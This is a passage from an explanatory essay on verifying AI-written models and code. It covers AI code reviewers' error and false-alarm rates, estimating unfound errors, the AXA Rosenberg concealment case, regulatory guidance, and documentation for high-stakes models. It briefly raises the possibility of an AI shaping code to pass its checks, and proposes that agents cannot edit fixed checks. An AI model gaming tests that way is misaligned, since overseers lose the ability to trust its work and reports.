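Eight readings caught more faults than one but raised many more false alarms, so a clean result was only slightly stronger evidence that the code was correct. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed code it had written, a clean result was almost no evidence of correctness. Haiku may be a weaker reviewer in general, so self-review may not fully explain its poorer result. Faults in the general code were harder to find because those programs had already passed a set of visible tests. Some of the scientific programs labelled faulty may be correct, since other researchers have found mistakes in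 that benchmark's tests.

The reviewer's instructions made a large difference. In an earlier version of the experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra received a description of the whole scientific problem. Over eight readings it flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, sometimes because a program written for one step did not solve the whole problem. When the instructions named the step to review, it flagged 36.0%, but it also caught fewer faults. On general code, telling the reviewer to "find what the visible tests do not cover" increased the number of faulty programs it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56, though it probably flagged more correct programs too.

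Unclear specifications also limited the reviewers. Three families of AI reviewers all missed the same 57 of the 110 faulty general programs. For 44 of those, two AI raters judged that the specification did not settle what the program should do.

False alarms matter because people stop reading reports that are usually wrong. *RTLReviewBench* found that AI reviewers of chip designs rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct designs. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict helped more than any other change tested. False alarms were much rarer in Sabry's experiment. After Sabry corrected the labels, the AI reviewers rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix the code. If 10 out of 100 programs are faulty, that difference adds about two false alarms. But when reviewers correctly rejected a program, their fix passed the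 tests 93% of the time.

Adding AI reviewers has limited benefit if they make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research on teams of agents, describes a panel of nine AI judges that was worth about two independent votes.

An AI reviewer and an ordinary program can complement each other. Dong tested both on scientific reports in which some numbers were wrong. A program that traced every number to its source caught all 49 reports that didn't match their own results files or logs, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared everywhere. The AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25, though it gave no sound reason for two of them.

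### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two reviewers can estimate how many errors they have both missed without planting any. Suppose they check the same model separately. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If that reviewer also found half of all the errors in the model, then the 10 they found are half the total, and the total is 20. In general,

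estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) / errors found by both,

which here is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors between them, so about 4 remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. If 5 errors had been on both lists, the estimated total would be 24, with 7 still unseen. If 7 had been on both, the total would be 17, with 2 unseen. Before making the estimate, the reviewers need to remove false alarms and agree on when two descriptions refer to the same error.

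The formula assumes that an error one reviewer finds is no easier for the other. Real errors vary in difficulty, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a model has 15 easy errors, each of which a reviewer has a 70% chance of finding, and 15 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each reviewer finds

15 × 0.7 + 15 × 0.1 = 12 errors,

and they have 15 × 0.49 + 15 × 0.01 = 7.5 in common. The formula gives 12 × 12 / 7.5 = 19 errors, when there are really 30. The reviewers would expect to have missed about 3 but would actually have missed 13 or 14. Errors that neither reviewer could ever find, such as a misunderstanding they share, don't affect the estimate at all.

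Very different reviewers reduce this problem. Dong planted faults in 140 datasets and checked them with an AI reviewer and with a program based on the data's documentation. The program flagged 92 of the faulty datasets and the AI flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, so they had 45 in common. Someone who didn't know the true number would have estimated

92 × 65 / 45 = 133,

which is only 5% too low.

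If the reviewers look for different things, the estimate can be too high. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of statistical analyses and found little overlap. The AI reviewers caught bugs that silently corrupted calculations, and numbers typed into reports that didn't match the code's output. A small overlap could mean that many errors remain, or just that one reviewer read the code while the other thought about the method. To find out which, both reviewers would have to check the same part of the analysis for the same kinds of error. If they still find no errors in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate, and they should keep looking.

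## Who answers for a model that an AI has built

Finding an error does little good if nobody corrects it. AXA Rosenberg, an investment firm in California, managed its clients' money with a computer model that chose shares largely without human involvement. In June 2009 an employee found a serious error in the code, but the clients didn't hear about it until more than nine months later.

The account comes from *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), a settlement between the firm's co-founder and chairman and the SEC, which regulates US investment firms. Rosenberg neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. One part of the model estimated risks, and another, the optimizer, weighed them against expected returns to choose a portfolio. In April 2007 the firm introduced a new risk model, and two programmers wrote the code that connected it to the optimizer. Some risk figures arrived as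 percentages and others as decimals, and the code failed to convert the decimals. The error affected common factor risks, which many shares have because they belong to the same industry or country.

Suppose a portfolio has a risk of 20% from individual companies and an independent risk of 15% from their industries. The total is

√(20² + 15²) = 25%.

If the second figure arrives as 0.15, the optimizer calculates √(20² + 0.15²), which still rounds to 20.0%. Industry risk adds almost nothing to the total, so the optimizer does little to limit how much money goes into one industry. Clients were complaining that their portfolios were overexposed to certain industries, and the SEC attributed the overexposure partly to the error.

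The employee found the error by comparing a newer risk model with the one from 2007, and wanted to fix it immediately. Rosenberg, who had programmed the original model, told the staff to keep quiet about the error and leave it until the new version came out. He did not ask anyone to estimate its effect. That October, a director asked about the model's poor performance, and Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. An employee told the chief executive in November. The firm informed its clients on 15 April 2010, two weeks after SEC examiners arrived at its offices. The error had affected more than 600 portfolios and cost them about $217 million.

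According to the SEC (2012), these were its first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model. The clients recovered all their losses, and the penalties came to $27.5 million. The SEC acted against the concealment of the error, not the programming mistake itself. It took no action against a senior executive who had argued for telling the chief executive and later cooperated with investigators.

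The technical check exposed the fault by comparing two models. But only Rosenberg and a few trusted employees had full access to the code, and the person who had built the model also decided whether to disclose the error. Having an AI write the code would not remove that conflict of interest, because the people who commissioned and promoted the model would still have reputations to protect.

### What official rules require

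In the UK, the West Coast rail franchise failure led to a review of government models by Sir Nicholas Macpherson, then the Treasury's most senior official. The government's guide to checking analysis followed in 2015. The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), defines four roles:

- The commissioner asks for the analysis and agrees what it must do.
- The analyst designs it, carries it out and does the first checks.
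- The assurer reviews those checks, adds others and reports errors.
- The approver decides whether the checking was adequate.

A team can fill any of these roles, but one individual must be accountable for each. On a small job one person may take several roles, but never both analyst and assurer. An analyst who has one coding agent write the code and another review it has still filled only the analyst's role. Someone else has to answer for the review, even if they also use AI to do it.

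The amount of checking depends on the stakes, the method's complexity and novelty, how long people will use the model, and how heavily the decision relies on it. Departments should also publish a list of their most important models at least once a year. The 2025 edition adds advice on "black box" models, including AI, whose inner workings people can't easily see or understand. For these models, it puts more weight on design and on experts' checks of the output. It does not mention ordinary code that an AI has written. Anyone could open the admissions script and follow its formulas, but perhaps nobody has, so it falls between the two categories.

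US banks also got new guidance in April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) to replace the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. It ties the amount of oversight to a model's materiality, meaning its purpose and how much business depends on it. It also calls for "effective challenge" by people with enough expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get it changed. The employee at AXA Rosenberg evidently lacked that standing, despite having the expertise.

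The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and it does not mention AI-written code. It appears to cover a conventional credit-risk model even when a coding agent writes it, but not the agent itself. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to request information on generative and agentic AI.

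The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet. If a bank interpreted that exclusion broadly, it could check the statistical formula in a script like the admissions one and ignore the steps that load and join the data, where two of the four faults are. But the guidance lists poor inputs as a source of risk, so a careful bank would check those steps too.

Two other regulators take a similar approach. The Bank of England's 2023 principles for banks call for a named senior manager to take overall responsibility for managing model risk. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 covers AI models that produce evidence for decisions about medicines, not AI that writes ordinary statistical code. It bases the amount of checking on how much a decision depends on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do.

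### Relying on code that nobody has read

Suppose a coding agent writes a finance ministry's model of a new tax. The model passes its tests, but no person has read the code. The case for letting the minister rely on it has three premises:

1. Reading code is a weak way to find errors.
2. Tests can give better evidence.
3. People already trust code they have not read.

Good evidence supports the first premise. Even the human-only teams in the replication trial with ChatGPT missed more than three-quarters of the known errors, though readers with a specific checklist would probably do better.

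The second premise depends on what the tests compare the code with. Philip Ewels, a contributor to OpenAI's field report, used agents to combine 15 quality-control tools for RNA sequencing into one program. He checked it by running a standard analysis with the old tools and again with the new program, then comparing the values, columns, headers and filenames. He did not review the code line by line. He used real data from several organisms, because many problems appeared only at realistic scale. The agents wrote the first version in days, but getting its output to match took another month. The new program cut the running time from more than 15 hours to 15 minutes.

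Ewels's comparison was probably better evidence than any amount of reading the code. But a model of a new tax has no earlier model to compare it with. The ministry can work out the tax for some invented households by hand and compare the results with the model's. This checks the tax rules in the model, but not its estimate of how people will change their behaviour.

The people who maintain a program may also reject code that passes its tests. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* cites a METR study in which maintainers would have rejected about half the solutions that passed a popular coding benchmark. Some of those rejections may have been about style, but code that is hard to follow is also more difficult to correct.

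The usual example for the third premise is a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. Programmers almost never read those instructions. Brent Pedersen, another contributor to the field report, thinks people will almost certainly stop reading ordinary code eventually too. The comparison is weak for now, because a compiler translates a language with precise rules, and popular compilers have so many users that somebody is likely to notice a serious fault. The tax model starts from a request in English and may have only one user.

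Software that a bank buys from another company is a closer comparison. The Federal Reserve accepts that the bank may never see the code, but still calls for the bank to test the product and monitor its results. The seller, though, presumably employs someone who understands the program, and there may be no such person when an agent writes a model that nobody reads.

#### Objections to relying on unread code

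One objection is that the tests may come from the same source as the code. James Ferguson read the code for his compression library after every round for this reason. His experience is weaker evidence for reading code than it first appears, because most of the errors were in the standard part of the library, where a stricter comparison with existing software might also have caught them. Ewels avoided the problem by never letting the agent judge its own output. The objection is a good reason to get tests from elsewhere, but it doesn't show that someone must read the code.

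A harder objection to answer is that people often settle the specification while they write the code. The tax model might need a rule for couples who separate halfway through the year, a case nobody considered until the program had to handle it. A human programmer might stop and ask, but an agent may choose a rule and continue, and the tests won't cover the case if nobody thought of it. Despite his prediction about unread code, Pedersen makes the related point that software changes during implementation as its author comes to understand the problem, and that people who leave themselves out of that process don't gain the understanding.

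Early versions of HelixForge, a program that inserts mutations into DNA data, did not fully handle overlapping insertions and deletions, and they produced genomes that looked plausible but were wrong. The developers found that agents tended to skip difficult cases unless the specification mentioned them. They made the program stop with an error whenever it could not make an edit safely. Ewels had less of this trouble because the old tools had already settled how to handle most such cases.

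Asking the agent to list its choices helps, but it can list only those it recognises as choices. It might record how it treats separated couples but not mention that a library function skips missing incomes by default.

The last objection is that someone must be able to explain and correct the model. After the West Coast competition, officials had to prepare to defend their calculations in court. A clear specification and a few worked examples would explain most results better than thousands of lines of code. Correcting the model is harder, because someone has to find the faulty line, change it, and work out what else the change affects.

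AI agents can do much of the work of rewriting a model's code. In early 2026 two agents moved MHCflurry, a program that predicts which protein fragments immune cells can detect, to a different machine-learning library. They changed nearly 10,000 lines in about 130 files. The new version's predictions closely matched the old version's on 315 test cases. But the agents kept introducing subtle errors, and the developers had to do a great deal of questioning and checking to remove them. Some of the developers had written the original program, so they knew what it was supposed to do. A ministry that had never understood its tax model would find the same job much harder.

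An official can reasonably rely on unread code when it replaces a trusted program and matches that program's output on plenty of real data. With a new policy model, someone who knows the subject should read at least the lines that determine how the program selects rows, joins tables, handles missing values, converts units and passes numbers to library functions. In a program of several thousand lines, these may be only a few hundred.

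In the admissions script, such a reader would probably notice that the seven-day average was centred and that the join dropped unmatched regions. To find the variance fault, they would have to look up what input the forecasting function requires. They would miss the 99s without also checking the data or its documentation, so the script would still need its tests.

### Living with known errors

Correcting every error before anyone uses a model is unrealistic. Global climate models often contain more than a million lines of code. Eos describes interviews with developers of the German model ICON, who sometimes leave a suspected bug alone because they judge its effect too small to justify the work of finding it. A crash doesn't always lead to a repair either, because researchers trade stability for speed and sometimes push the model beyond what it can handle. When they do pursue a bug, many treat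 the work as science, forming hypotheses about how it would change the model's behaviour and then testing them.

Rosenberg also put off a repair, but he did not estimate the error's effect, and he hid the error from clients. The climate modellers at least consider the effect first, though the effect of a bug that nobody has tracked down is hard to measure, so their judgement could be wrong.

The developers consider ICON "good enough" for forecasting weather and for studying how carbon dioxide affects global temperatures. But whether a bug matters depends on how the model is used, and users can't judge that if they don't know about the bug. If the admissions forecast is 2% too high in weeks with a public holiday, a manager who knows this can allow for it when the forecast is just above 500 beds.

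Proske, who conducted the interviews, notes that climate scientists seldom acknowledge bugs in their publications. In *A case for open communication of bugs in climate models*, Proske, Brüggemann and colleagues argue for discussing bugs openly, and Gärtner, Proske and colleagues (2025) want every modelling group to document them. A public list of known bugs might make a model look worse than a rival with no list, which is one reason for all groups to adopt the practice together.

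### A record for a high-stakes model

An organisation that relies on an AI-built model needs a record that lets someone outside the project see what the model should do, how people checked it, and what happens when it is wrong. Most of the ingredients already appear in the Government Analysis Function's guide, which recommends a signed specification, logs of decisions and assumptions, and a statement of the checks and known limits. AI-written code requires some additions. For the admissions forecast, the record could contain six parts:

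1. **The specification.** A page or two that a bed manager can understand. It states that the forecast covers new admissions over the next seven days, uses only data available that morning, and treats 99 as a missing day. The person who asked for the forecast signs it.
2. **The agent's choices.** The AI model and version, its instructions, and each choice that the specification left open, with the alternatives and their effect. One entry might be that the script fills missing days from the same site's other days, and that leaving them out would lower weekly totals by 5%. A named person accepts or changes each choice.
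3. **Checks fixed in advance.** Each check has a tolerance and a consequence. For example, the number of cases must be identical before and after the join, or the program stops. An 80% range must contain the true value in 76% to 84% of 400 simulations, or the script goes back for repair. The agent can't edit these checks.
4. **Results with planted errors.** If the checks caught 14 of 20, the record lists the six they missed. These show managers where a clean result means little.
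5. **An independent rebuild of key figures.** Someone who has not seen the code works from the specification and recalculates the national case total, the central forecast and the range for several past weeks. Rebuilding the whole program is usually unnecessary.
6. **A route for corrections.** The record names someone outside the project who receives reports of errors and can suspend the forecast.

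Checks designed to find honest mistakes are weaker against code that a person or an AI has shaped to pass them.

The log of choices is useful during development too. HelixForge's developers kept readable design notes alongside the code. The notes carried the project's assumptions between agent sessions and from one AI model to its successor, and let human reviewers see those assumptions. An agent's notes on its own work can be wrong, though, so a reviewer should compare a sample of them with the code.

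#### Correcting errors and telling users

The route for corrections would have made the most difference at AXA Rosenberg. It needs deadlines, because a team can always find reasons to wait for the next version. The health service might require a rough estimate of an error's effect within one working day, and a warning to users the same day if the error could have changed a decision. Staff should send the warning without waiting for the repair. They can then rerun past forecasts from the saved copies of each morning's data to see which decisions the error affected.

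The UK's Department for Education responded better than Rosenberg did. After making an error in its school funding figures for 2024–25, it investigated why its checks had failed, then commissioned and published an outside review. According to the Government Analysis Function, the reviewers praised the team for taking responsibility. People are more likely to report their mistakes if they see others treated that way.

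#### Errors across several models

Large organisations need a list of their models as well as a record for each. The Federal Reserve recommends assessing risks that could affect several models at once, such as reliance on the same data or method. Relying on the same coding agent is a similar risk. Suppose one agent writes 40 of a bank's models and sometimes treats missing payments as zero. If each model has a 5% chance of containing that error, the bank should expect to find it in about two of them. Staff who discover the error in one model may miss the other unless the list includes which agent and version wrote each model, so that they know to search the remaining 39.

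### Who maintains the model

Models also need maintenance when nobody has found an error. Pedersen's Python library for genetic data, cyvcf2, is more than ten years old, and most of its recorded code changes deal with installation problems and the other software it depends on. Agents are good at this tedious work. For one overhaul, the maintainers had agents prepare a small change and a large one, and chose the large one after reviews by people and other agents had improved it. They could be confident in it largely because people had already written thorough tests for the library.

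Another problem is that when code is easy to produce, several teams may each write their own version of the same tool. OpenAI's report warns that reviewers could then be divided among so many versions that none gets enough checking for real use. The new version of STAR went to scverse, an established scientific community, so that its future would not depend on one developer. The original author of FastQC, a program for checking sequencing data, did not want a version in another language to replace it, so Ewels put the improvements into the existing program, which became about three times as fast.

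Ferguson and his collaborators' rule is not to build a tool unless you are prepared to support it. For a hospital forecast, that means naming an owner and a deputy, giving them time for the work, and transferring responsibility when either leaves. The owner should rerun the checks whenever the data format, a software library or the code changes. The record also needs an expiry date, after which the service stops using the forecast unless someone has reviewed it.

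### A record for a low-stakes model

Nobody should prepare all six parts for a chart in a staff newsletter. The Government Analysis Function bases the amount of checking on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. A rough calculation can help. Suppose a model has passed its tests and still has a 12% chance of containing an error, and a £2,000 review would find half of such errors. If an error would cost £500,000, the review saves an average of

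0.12 × 0.5 × £500,000 = £30,000.

If an error would cost only £1,000, the review saves £60 and isn't worth doing. These probabilities will often be guesses, but in this example they would have to be wrong by a factor of 15 to change the first decision and by a factor of more than 30 to change the second.

Half a page is enough for the newsletter chart, giving the question, the source of the data, the agent used, the number of rows before and after each join, one figure worked out by hand, and the name of the person responsible. A colleague can spend ten minutes checking it. UK government analysts need a second person to do this even for small jobs, because the guide requires some independent checking of all analysis.

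The record should also state what the model is not for. According to OpenAI's report, much of the software that scientists now depend on began as a prototype for a single paper. Similarly, a script that an agent wrote in an afternoon for a newsletter could be used two winters later to decide ward openings. Before anyone uses the model for a new purpose, the owner should reassess the stakes and complete the missing parts of the record.
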